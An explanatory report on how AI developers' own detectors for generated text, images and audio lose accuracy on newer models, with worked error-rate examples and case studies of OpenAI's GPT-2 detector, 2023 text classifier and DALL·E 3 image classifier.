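# Why AI developers' own output detectors lag their newest generators

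## What a developer's own detector does and how it falls behind

Several AI developers offer a detector for their own output, a tool that takes a text, image or recording and reports whether one of the developer's models produced it. In 2025 ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, stated on the web page for its *AI Speech Classifier* that the tool did not reliably classify audio from the company's own Eleven v3 model. ElevenLabs could have made as many test recordings as it liked with that model before releasing it.

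### Four ways to recognise one's own output

Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, describes four methods, which differ most in what has to happen while the model is generating.

A classifier doesn't need anything added to content when it is generated, so it can recognise content made before the classifier existed. The developer collects examples of the model's output and of content made by people, then trains a second model to tell them apart. The classifier detects traces that generation leaves by accident, such as a preference for certain words or faint irregularities in an image. Because these traces are accidental, the developer can't guarantee that the next model will leave the same ones. The code of practice in the European Commission's *Transparency of AI generated content* (2026) calls this method forensic detection and treats it as an optional addition to detecting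 deliberate markings.

A watermark is such a marking, a signal that the generator hides in the wording, pixels or sound as it produces them. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, points out that a developer cannot add the most common kind of text watermark to a finished text, because embedding it requires access to the model. Detection requires only the secret key and the way the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The old detector can therefore find the watermark in a new model's output, but only if the developer builds the same watermark into the new model.

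Signed metadata is a record, stored alongside the content, of where a file came from. The developer's software attaches it when a user exports the file and signs it cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. The usual standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. A screenshot of the content does not include the record. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the file format must have room for the record, which free-form text lacks.

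The fourth method is to log each output, or a fingerprint of it (a condensed descriptor, similar to a hash), and compare any queried item with the log. This needs a registry database, as IPTC's *EU AI transparency code of practice June 2026* (2026) notes, and the developer has to add every new output to it. Srinivasan objects mainly on privacy grounds, since a full log means indefinitely keeping everything users have generated.

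*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) divides detection methods into those that need the cooperation of the model's builder and those that do not. A developer checking its own models can use all four methods: watermarks, metadata records, logs and classifiers. OpenAI and ElevenLabs nevertheless both released classifiers, the only one of the four that does not use the developer's control over generation. Engineers decide whether a new model's output is watermarked, labelled with metadata or logged, but how well a classifier works on that output depends on how closely its traces resemble those of older models. Only measurement can establish this.

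### Thresholds and error rates

A classifier usually computes a score for an item and flags it if the score passes a threshold, and watermark detectors often do the same. In Puccetti's example, 72 of a passage's 100 tokens belong to the set that the watermark favours. The passage scores 4.4, above the threshold of 4.0, so the detector flags it. A passage without the watermark has 51 such tokens out of 91 and scores 1.15.

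The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of a generator's outputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of other content that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both. Since a false flag can seriously harm a student or an author, the usual practice is to hold the false positive rate at a small value, often 1%, and get the highest detection rate possible within that limit.

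Precision is the share of flagged items that came from the generator, and it depends on the mix of material as well as on the detector. ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier* documentation gives 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified audio, so the tool misses one in five unmodified ElevenLabs clips. If half of the test clips came from ElevenLabs, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.8%. On a platform where one clip in a hundred comes from ElevenLabs, the same tool would have a precision of only about 50%. Accuracy alone is an even worse guide. Srinivasan describes a spam filter that passes every message and is still 99% accurate, because only 1% of the mail is spam.

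A new model can lower a classifier's detection rate even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the classifier's scores for human content are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The developer trained the classifier on outputs of the old model, whose scores have the same spread around a mean of 3. The threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below that mean, so the classifier flags about 75% of the old model's outputs. If the developer then releases a new model whose scores have the same spread around a mean of 1.5, the threshold is 0.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the classifier flags about 20% of the new model's outputs.

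| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3 | 1.5 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision if half of all files come from the model | 99% | 95% |
| Precision if one file in twenty does | 80% | just over 50% |

The false positive rate stays the same because neither the human content nor the threshold has changed. Nothing in the tool's behaviour warns the user. If one file in twenty comes from the model, the share of files flagged falls from 4.7% to about 2%, which looks the same as a fall in AI use. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. A threshold of 0.83 would bring the detection rate back to 75% but would also flag 20% of human content.

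Real detectors show the same pattern. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected 10,866 AI-generated images that had circulated on the platform X between 2023 and 2025, matched them with as many authentic ones, and tested existing detectors on both sets. The detection rate of RINE, a research classifier for synthetic images, fell from 74.69% in early 2023 to 39.34% in late 2025. False positive rates stayed within a narrow range, and RINE's was about 31% over the whole period, so its decline came almost entirely from missing more AI images.

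Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, all older than ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on the rewrites from each company's earlier versions and tested them on the next version's, at a false positive rate of 1%. Just before the release of Muse-Glimmer, such classifiers caught over 99% of the rewrites from Meta's models, but they caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's own.

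Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest that a drop like the one from 3 to 1.5 in the worked example happens because the new model leaves different traces. A classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, so the traces were there, but the older classifiers were measuring different ones. Newer classifiers also failed on an older model, as those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The further apart two versions were in their word frequencies, the less well a classifier for one worked on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. A drop can also happen because the new model writes more like a person. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* observes that nothing stops the distribution of AI content from coming arbitrarily close to that of natural content, and in that case retraining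 would not help either.

*LLMTrace* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, also found no sign that newer generators are inherently harder to detect. One of its detectors did better on more recent models, probably because its training data covered them well and some of the older, smaller ones poorly. The 1.5 in the example is therefore a position on the old classifier's scale, and a retrained classifier might well put the same outputs at 3 or higher.

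### Three failures that look alike

When a detector does not flag a file, the user cannot tell why. There are at least three possible reasons, and accounts of failed detectors often do not distinguish between them.

A version gap is a fall in the detection rate on the outputs of a model released after the developer built the detector. Measuring it requires running the same detector, at the same threshold, on comparable material from the older and the newer model. Version gaps are common but far from inevitable. Nakajima and Mizuno tested classifiers trained on the predecessors of 20 model versions, and for 18 of those versions the classifiers still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. The rate collapsed for the other two, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, and was 26.6% for GPT-5. Age by itself predicted little. A classifier trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by the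 much later Qwen3.8, while one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% from GPT-5 onward.

Some detectors with a different design may avoid this problem. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, large general-purpose models that judge a text directly, attributed 200 stories from after their training cutoffs about as accurately as they did the rest of the study's fiction.

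Another reason is that the detector was weak from the start, with a low detection rate even on the models it was built for. OpenAI's text watermark is a recent example. At a false positive rate of 1% and before any strengthening of the signal, OpenAI measured detection rates between 42.2% for Romanian and 69.0% for Spanish on text that its own current system had marked.

A detector's weakness on a new model is easy to mistake for a version gap when there is no figure for older models. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, a commercial classifier that some journals and conferences use. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but across all 23 versions its miss rate was not significantly related to release date. GPT-5, one of the later models, was the easiest to catch, with 6.5% missed. Pangram also missed more rewrites in the health sciences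 (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%), although the same models wrote both.

Finally, the content may lie outside the detector's coverage, meaning the model versions, products and dates whose outputs it can recognise. According to a November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT watermarks its text in the EU, but business customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) have to switch the watermark on. The page also lists exemptions for some image and video models that OpenAI plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and sora-2, so this gap affects older models. Better training would not help the detector recognise any of this content, because the content never contained the signal.

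A detector's coverage can also depend on the subject. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs written by recent models, and the detector flagged 36% of them. Pangram's own report on the product excludes mathematical prompts from its evaluation, so the company had made no claim about proofs. With a new threshold that allowed 0.1% false positives on human mathematical writing, the detection rate on the same proofs rose to 87.5%. Most of the misses came from a threshold that did not suit mathematics, and the underlying score still separated human and AI proofs fairly well.

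A version gap requires retraining the detector on the new model's output. A weak detector needs a better method or more material per item. A lack of coverage requires marking more products or resetting the threshold for a new kind of content. OpenAI's classifiers, ElevenLabs' speech classifier and the watermark detectors of 2026 each had at least one of these three problems, and some had more than one.

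### Why "not detected" does not mean "made by a person"

A developer's own detector tests only for that developer's output. OpenAI's text detector should not flag an essay from Google's Gemini, because OpenAI's models didn't write it. Srinivasan points out that someone who wants to rule out AI altogether would have to try every developer's detector, and even if every result was negative, they could still worry about a model whose detector they hadn't tried.

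A negative result is weak evidence even for a single developer's products. OpenAI says its tool may find no signal in content that passed through an OpenAI product. The content may predate the signals or come from an unsupported model or export path. Someone may have stripped the metadata, compression or cropping may have damaged the watermark, or an audio clip may be too short. Two checks on the same file can also disagree. In the sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance* documentation for programmers, the check on an image returns "detected" for Content Credentials and "not_detected" for the watermark. Anyone who looked only at the watermark would wrongly conclude that the image, which carries OpenAI's signature, did not come from OpenAI.

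In the worked example, the classifier leaves 99% of human files and 80% of the new model's files unflagged. In a folder with equal numbers of each, about 45% of the unflagged files would therefore come from the model.

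## OpenAI's two text classifiers, 2019 and 2023

OpenAI has released two classifiers for AI-written text. It published the first in November 2019 together with the largest version of its language model GPT-2, whose output the classifier recognised with about 95% accuracy. It released the second, which was meant for text from any developer's models, to the public on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July. The 2019 classifier did fail to reliably detect text from later models, although the measurements are imperfect. The 2023 classifier caught only 26% of the AI-written texts in OpenAI's launch test, so its withdrawal is poor evidence about the effect of new models.

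### A detector released with its model

GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. The other three followed over the next nine months. In May OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four models, so researchers could start training detectors before the two largest came out.

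*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes three detectors that OpenAI built. The simplest used weighted counts of words and word pairs. On a test set that was half human-written, it correctly classified 88% of texts when the other half came from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% when it came from the largest. GPT-2 generated those texts by sampling from its whole vocabulary. When OpenAI restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most probable words at each step, the same detector's accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. Another detector needed no training and measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to a text. It was less accurate than the word-count detector on the restricted output, at 83% to 85%.

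The detector that OpenAI released in November was based on RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words and does not generate text. OpenAI fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on passages labelled as either GPT-2 output or human writing. The human passages came from WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. The detector distinguished the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output from human writing with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI called this figure a detection rate in its announcement, but Solaiman and colleagues report it as accuracy, tested on 5,000 human and 5,000 generated passages. With an even split, the false positive rate could be as high as 10% at that accuracy. OpenAI considered the detector too inaccurate to use on its own and recommended combining it with metadata, human judgement and public education.

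OpenAI trained its GPT-2 detector on output from the largest GPT-2 model and released both on the same day, so the detector did not lag the generator.

### Which way detection transferred

Solaiman and colleagues also tested how well a detector trained on one kind of GPT-2 text works on another. They trained a detector for each combination of the four model sizes and three sampling methods, and tested each one on all twelve kinds of text.

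A sampling method is a rule for picking the next token from the probabilities the model computes. At temperature 1, the program draws from the whole vocabulary in proportion to those probabilities. Top-K sampling draws only from the K most probable tokens, here 40. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value p, which the researchers varied between 0.8 and 1.

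Detection transferred well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. The detector trained on top-K text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 99.1% of the time on that model and 99.3% on the smallest. A detector trained on the smallest model's top-K text was right 99.9% of the time on that model, but its accuracy fell to 98.5%, 96.5% and 89.5% as the generator grew. OpenAI expected this trend to continue. Developers usually face this second case, because they are applying an old detector to text from a newer and larger model.

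Sampling made a much bigger difference than size. Both detectors in the table learned from the largest GPT-2.

| Text in the test | Accuracy after training on top-K text | Accuracy after training on nucleus text |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, smallest model | 50.5% | 96.7% |
| Temperature 1, largest model | 50.2% | 94.4% |
| Top-K, smallest model | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Top-K, largest model | 99.1% | 96.4% |
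| Nucleus, smallest model | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| Nucleus, largest model | 73.3% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-K text was nearly perfect on that kind of text but no better than a coin toss on text that the same model had produced at temperature 1. Changing a sampling setting can therefore make a classifier fail, even when the model stays the same. Training on nucleus text lowered accuracy on top-K text by about three percentage points and gave good results on everything else. Training on a mixture of sampling methods also helped, including on text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Earlier detectors had been weak on such text. In one experiment, accuracy fell to 76% after GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

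### Grover and the advantage of owning the generator

A developer has access to its own generator, which an outside detector company may not have. Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether this access helps with detection. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes news articles, in three sizes with the same architecture as GPT-2. They turned Grover into a detector by adding a final layer that labels an article as human-written or machine-written, and compared it with detectors based on other language models. They trained each detector on 5,000 generated and 5,000 human articles.

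| Detector (parameters) | Grover 124M text | Grover 355M text | Grover 1.5B text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (1.5 billion) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Grover (355 million) | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| BERT (340 million) | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| Grover (124 million) | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |

In the paper's abstract, Grover scores 92% on its own text, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Part of that difference is due to size, since the winning Grover was more than four times as large as any rival. At roughly equal size, Grover still led on the hardest text, with 79.5% against 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT, a Google model related to RoBERTa.

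Zellers and colleagues attribute the lead to the improbable tokens that sampling leaves out. With nucleus sampling, every token in a generated article comes from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the generator's probability. A human article of n tokens meets that condition with probability pⁿ, which is about one in 700 million for p = 0.96 and 500 tokens. A detector that assigns nearly the same probabilities as the generator can detect the missing tokens more easily than BERT, which models text differently. Sampling from the whole vocabulary keeps the improbable tokens, but the text then drifts further from human language as the article gets longer, because the model was trained only to continue human text and has to continue its own. Detection was hardest at intermediate values of p, from about 0.94 to 0.98.

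The same reasoning probably explains the chance-level accuracy in OpenAI's experiments. A detector trained on top-K text can do very well by checking whether rare words are absent, but that check is useless on text sampled from the whole vocabulary.

In OpenAI's tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same capacity at recognising GPT-2's text, so the generator was not its own best detector. The two groups used different kinds of text and different rival models, so their results may both be right, but together they give little reason to think that owning the generator's weights is decisive for detection.

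Having enough of the generator's output matters more. When Zellers and colleagues trained detectors on between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover, accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from the next smaller Grover raised it to about 78%, and using 5,000 articles from the largest model raised it to about 92%. Old outputs can thus partly substitute for new ones. Outsiders may have to rely on old outputs for a while, but a developer can generate 5,000 samples before anyone else has seen the model.

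Larger generators were harder to detect even when the detector had trained on their output. Under that condition, the smallest Grover detector's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 71.3% as the generator grew. A version gap did not cause this decline, and a bigger detector mostly removed it.

### The GPT-2 detector on later models

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The GPT-2 detector remained available as an online demo and a download, and many people tried it on text it was not designed to detect.

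OpenAI's GPT-2 detector at first did surprisingly well on ChatGPT's output. In spring 2023, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues ran 54 documents through 14 detection tools for *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023). The GPT-2 detector recognised 17 of the 18 unedited ChatGPT texts and ranked third in overall accuracy. It flagged none of the nine texts that people had written in English, but two of the nine that people had written in other languages and a program had translated. It missed more ChatGPT texts after light rewriting, recognising five of nine that had been edited manually and one of nine that had been paraphrased automatically.

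The detector did worse in other tests from the period. In a study by Gao and colleagues, summarised by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, it scored 50 scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT. It put the probability of being AI-written below 50% for 17 of them, so it missed about a third. In another small study, it rated one of two ChatGPT essays as 62% likely to be human-written before anyone had paraphrased the essay.

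When OpenAI launched its second classifier, it compared both tools by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, the earlier classifier scored 0.95 on a validation set and 0.43 on what OpenAI called a challenge set, where it gave human texts higher scores than AI texts slightly more often than the reverse.

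Some of the older classifier's fall from 0.95 to 0.43 must come from the difficulty of the challenge set, because the new classifier, trained on more recent models, also dropped on that set, from 0.97 to 0.66. The difference between 0.43 and 0.66 is better evidence of a version gap, because both scores come from the same texts. It fits OpenAI's statement that the new classifier was "significantly more reliable" on text from recent systems, although the two tools may have differed in more than their training data.

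By 2025 the GPT-2 detector was no longer useful for detecting text from newer models. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested it on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and as many from each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught between 0.25% and 0.55% of the AI passages, so it flagged a smaller share of AI text than of human text. Its AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on genre and model. Pangram caught at least 99.7% of the same AI passages at the same false positive rate, which shows that the passages had detectable features but the GPT-2 detector relied on the wrong ones.

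The study's result for human text needs caution, because the detector flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5. New generators cannot be the cause, since the human passages were older than all of them, and a detector with 95% accuracy on web text should flag at most one human passage in ten. Perhaps novels, reviews and résumés differ too much from the web pages it learned from. The figures would also fit a simpler explanation, that the study used the detector's score for "human" as its score for "AI". In that case, the detector flagged about 5% of human passages and less than 2% of AI ones. Under either explanation, the detector could not pick out the newer models' text.

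None of the outside tests included GPT-2 text for comparison, and their essays, abstracts and reviews differ from the passages in OpenAI's 2019 tests. They therefore cannot separate the effect of newer models from that of different material. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, came closer to separating them by fine-tuning RoBERTa, the same base model, separately on several generations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Each detector had a high detection rate on the model it was trained on, but transfer between generations worked better in one direction than in the other.

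However, a classifier trained on GPT-2 can still detect text from newer models if it relies on a trace that they share with GPT-2. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), a classifier trained only on text from the largest GPT-2 had an average AUC of 0.949 on five much newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Classifiers trained on each target model averaged 0.950. The paper is about the human-like word choices that sampling methods exclude, the kind of trace that Zellers and colleagues had identified in Grover.

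The practical usefulness of that is less certain. David found that detectors with a high AUC can still have detection rates near zero when the false positive rate must be very low, as a school or publisher would want. The result does show that a detector trained on GPT-2 text need not collapse as the GPT-2 detector did. That detector's failure is a version gap, probably a large one, but nobody has measured its size cleanly.

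### The AI Text Classifier of January 2023

OpenAI's second tool had a wider task than its first. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) presented a free web tool for judging whether any AI system had written a text, so a positive result did not mean that the text came from an OpenAI model. ChatGPT was two months old, teachers were asking how to recognise essays written by it, and other companies were offering detectors without saying much about their limits.

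The 2023 classifier was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI text on the same topic. The human text came from Wikipedia, WebText and answers people had written as examples of good responses for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI split each human text into a prompt and a response, then generated alternative responses to the prompt using a range of models from OpenAI and other organisations. Training on several developers' models should make a classifier less dependent on patterns specific to any one developer's models.

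The tool sorted each text into one of five categories and did not show users a score. The Decoder reported how many of the challenge set's texts fell into each category.

| Label | Classifier score | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
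| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

OpenAI's headline figures, a detection rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, come from the bottom row. OpenAI set that threshold high to keep false positives down. A lower threshold would not have made the tool reliable. Counting "possibly" as a positive result raises the detection rate to 54% and the false positive rate to 30%. Counting "unclear" as well raises them to 88% and 80%. The classifier labeled half of all human texts "unclear" and only 20% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to be AI-generated.

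The launch post listed the classifier's weaknesses. It was very unreliable on short texts, did much worse in languages other than English and could not be trusted on code. It could not judge predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which looks the same whoever writes it. People could edit AI text to evade it. It was sometimes extremely confident in wrong answers on text unlike its training data. OpenAI had not evaluated it on student essays, which teachers wanted to check, or on text written jointly by a person and an AI.

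Outside tests broadly agreed. Of the 18 unedited ChatGPT texts in the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, the new classifier labelled nine "likely" AI-generated and another four "possibly". It wrongly flagged none of the 18 human texts, but a classifier with a 9% false positive rate would do that by chance about one time in five. Nine of 18 is well above the 26% it caught in OpenAI's challenge set, which suggests that the challenge set was harder than ordinary ChatGPT prose. The older GPT-2 detector caught 17 of the 18, although OpenAI had ranked the new classifier higher. Eighteen texts are too few to settle which tool was better, and the new one used a stricter threshold, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that the old detector lacked only newer training data. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content (2023)*, a benchmark of academic abstracts, rated the classifier's accuracy as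 inadequate on abstracts that ChatGPT had completed or polished, though slightly better than that of GPTZero and ZeroGPT.

### What the error rates meant for a school

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through the classifier, and AI wrote 200 of them. At a detection rate of 26%, the classifier flags 52 of the AI-written essays and misses 148. At a false positive rate of 9%, it also flags 72 of the 800 essays that students wrote themselves. Students therefore wrote 58% of the 124 flagged essays.

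A negative result is hardly more useful. AI wrote 148 of the 876 essays that the tool does not flag. That is 17%, only slightly below the 20% share for all the essays, which the teacher knew before the test.

With these error rates, a flagged essay is more likely than not to be AI-written only if AI wrote more than about 26% of all the essays. If the school also acts on the "possibly" label, it catches 108 AI essays and wrongly accuses 240 students. OpenAI had not measured the classifier on student essays, so the true numbers in a school could have been better or worse.

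### The withdrawal

OpenAI took the classifier offline on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a note added to the launch post. It wrote that it was researching better methods for identifying AI-generated text and had committed to building mechanisms for audio and images. OpenAI released no other text detector until its 2026 watermark.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in a later case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that publishes guidelines on synthetic media. Users had complained about the classifier's accuracy, and OpenAI worried that people were relying on it for consequential decisions despite its stated limitations. Better detection rates might even have made the second problem worse.

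The withdrawal of OpenAI's 2023 classifier is weak evidence that outside developers will fail too, because the classifier made little use of inside information. It learned from samples of text, as an outsider's would, and its training set included text from models that OpenAI did not own. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, drew a broader conclusion in Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). He argued that if the company behind ChatGPT had given up, with all its inside information, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin", which sells plagiarism software to universities. Turnitin's detector had already done better than OpenAI's in the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, catching 17 of the 18 unedited ChatGPT texts and wrongly flagging none of the 18 human ones, though Turnitin knew that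 it was being tested. Pangram's results in 2025 also suggest that outsiders can build effective detectors.

OpenAI did not mention newer models in either explanation. At launch, it had said that classifiers like this one could be "updated and retrained based on successful attacks", meaning attempts to disguise AI text, but that it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long term. It had also found that the classifier did worse on the output of larger models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier suggested that AI text detectors might have a half-life of only a few months. OpenAI clearly expected such tools to become less accurate over time, but this one detected only 26% of AI-written text to begin with, so its detection rate could not fall much further.

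The classifier may still have got worse during its five and a half months online, because ChatGPT was changing. *ChatLog* (2023) put the same 1,000 questions to ChatGPT every day in March and April 2023 and ran the answers through classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers from January. Several of them, including one based on RoBERTa, recognised far fewer of the newer answers. No published test compares the results of OpenAI's classifier on older and newer ChatGPT text.

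Nobody outside OpenAI can run that comparison now. The GPT-2 detector is still available to download, so *RAID* (2024), a benchmark of text detectors, could include it five years after its release, and Jabarian and Imas could test it a year later. OpenAI offered the 2023 classifier only through the web page. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*, a user quoted the company as saying it did not plan to release the model weights.

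## OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image classifier and tests on later image generators

OpenAI built its next classifier to detect images from DALL·E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT in September 2023. In internal tests the classifier flagged about 98% of those images, whereas the 2023 text classifier had been weak from the start. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's standard image generator with a model that works differently. OpenAI's announcements of the classifier in 2024 and of its next detection tool in 2026 give no figure for the classifier on the new model, so the evidence on how well image classifiers work on later generators comes from academic detectors.

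### A classifier for one generator

OpenAI began comparing ways to identify its images in early 2023. In its case study for the Partnership on AI, OpenAI explains that people could fairly easily remove metadata or evade the watermarks of the time. A classifier examines the picture itself, so it can still work after a screenshot or a crop. Its main disadvantage was that the public could not use it unless OpenAI gave them access.

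OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* presented the classifier as an internal tool in October 2023. In early tests, it was over 99% accurate on unmodified images. Accuracy stayed above 95% after cropping, resizing or JPEG compression, and when pasted text or cutouts from real images covered a small part of the picture.

In May 2024, OpenAI invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to its DALL·E 3 image classifier. Its announcement, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, gave detection and false positive rates for an early version, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it can detect images made by its own software… mostly* reported the rates for edited images.

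| Images | Share flagged as DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, unmodified | about 98% |
| DALL·E 3, after cropping, compression or a change in saturation | about 95% to 97% |
| DALL·E 3, after a change in hue | 82% |
| Images not made with AI | less than about 0.5% |
| Images from other AI models | about 5% to 10% |

The classifier was meant to recognise DALL·E 3 images, so every flag on another model's image was a false positive. Engadget instead treated the last figure as a success rate, as if the tool should have caught the other 90% too.

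The classifier was much better at telling DALL·E 3 images from photographs than from other AI images. In a folder of 100 DALL·E 3 images and 900 photographs, it would flag 98 of the DALL·E 3 images and at most about five photographs, so about 96% of the flagged images would come from DALL·E 3. If the other 900 images came from other AI models instead, it would flag between 45 and 90 of them, and only 52% to 69% of the flagged images would come from DALL·E 3.

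The classifier's low detection rate on images from other AI models also suggests that it relied mostly on traces that few other generators left. A tool that attributes images to one company needs such traces, because a trace common to all generators can't identify which one made the picture. Common traces are also the most likely to remain when a company changes its generator, so a very specific classifier could lose more accuracy on the new generator's images. It would still recognise the DALL·E 3 images already in circulation.

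OpenAI's next model may reuse components or training data from DALL·E 3 and so resemble it more closely than a competitor's model does. The 5% to 10% figure therefore doesn't predict how well the classifier would detect that model's images.

### The models that replaced DALL·E 3

OpenAI released DALL·E 3's successor, 4o image generation, on 25 March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls it a new approach compared with the DALL·E 3 series. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*, it became the standard generator for all ChatGPT users, while DALL·E remained available through a separate custom version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2.

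DALL·E is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes some at each step until an image remains. OpenAI (2025) describes 4o image generation as autoregressive and built into ChatGPT. An autoregressive model generates an image piece by piece, basing each piece on the earlier ones, much as a language model generates text one token at a time.

GPT-4o may still use diffusion. The newsletter Interconnects reported a common guess that the model first generates the image in patches, from top left to bottom right, and then passes the result to a diffusion model, which starts from that image instead of random noise. If so, the final image could still contain traces of diffusion.

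In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a public verification tool that looks for Content Credentials and a watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the tool builds on "learnings" from the 2024 classifier. It doesn't say whether OpenAI had withdrawn the classifier or ever tested it on 4o image generation or a later model. Outsiders could test the classifier only with OpenAI's permission.

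It is therefore unknown how well the DALL·E 3 classifier detects images from later models. OpenAI had only ever described it as a tool for recognising DALL·E 3 images, so missing later models' images would not contradict the company's claims. However, a journalist who thought of it as a detector for ChatGPT images could still have been misled.

### The traces that image classifiers rely on

Many image classifiers look for signs of upsampling, the enlargement of a coarse image inside the generator. When a generator doubles an image's width and height, it computes each two-by-two block of new pixels from the same few coarse values, so the relationships between neighbouring pixels follow a pattern that repeats every two pixels. The pattern may be too faint to see, but a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different frequencies, can show it as isolated peaks.

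Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, describe how these traces changed between two generations of models. Before diffusion models, the leading generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Upsampling in GANs often leaves checkerboard patterns, and diffusion models can leave similar but subtler ones. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing can weaken or remove both kinds of pattern.

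Frequency patterns can be highly specific to particular generators. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) compares results that include those of a 2020 detector based on frequency spectra. The detector scores 99.9% on CycleGAN and 99.7% on StarGAN, both GANs, but between 48% and 52%, about as good as guessing, on every other generator, including four other GANs.

The decoder is another source of traces. Stable Diffusion and related models remove noise from a compressed version of the image, then use a separate network, the decoder, to turn the result into pixels. The decoder produces the fine detail, whatever the picture shows. Models with similar decoders may therefore leave similar traces even if they otherwise differ, and a new decoder may change a model's traces even if its name stays the same.

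Some detectors, such as DIRE, use the generator itself. DIRE takes an image, works backwards to the noise from which a diffusion model could have produced it, and then regenerates it. An image from that model tends to come back almost unchanged, while a photograph loses detail. Thakur and colleagues explain that DIRE can also recognise images from other diffusion models, because it relies on the diffusion process rather than on one model's flaws. That reasoning does not obviously extend to autoregressive generators.

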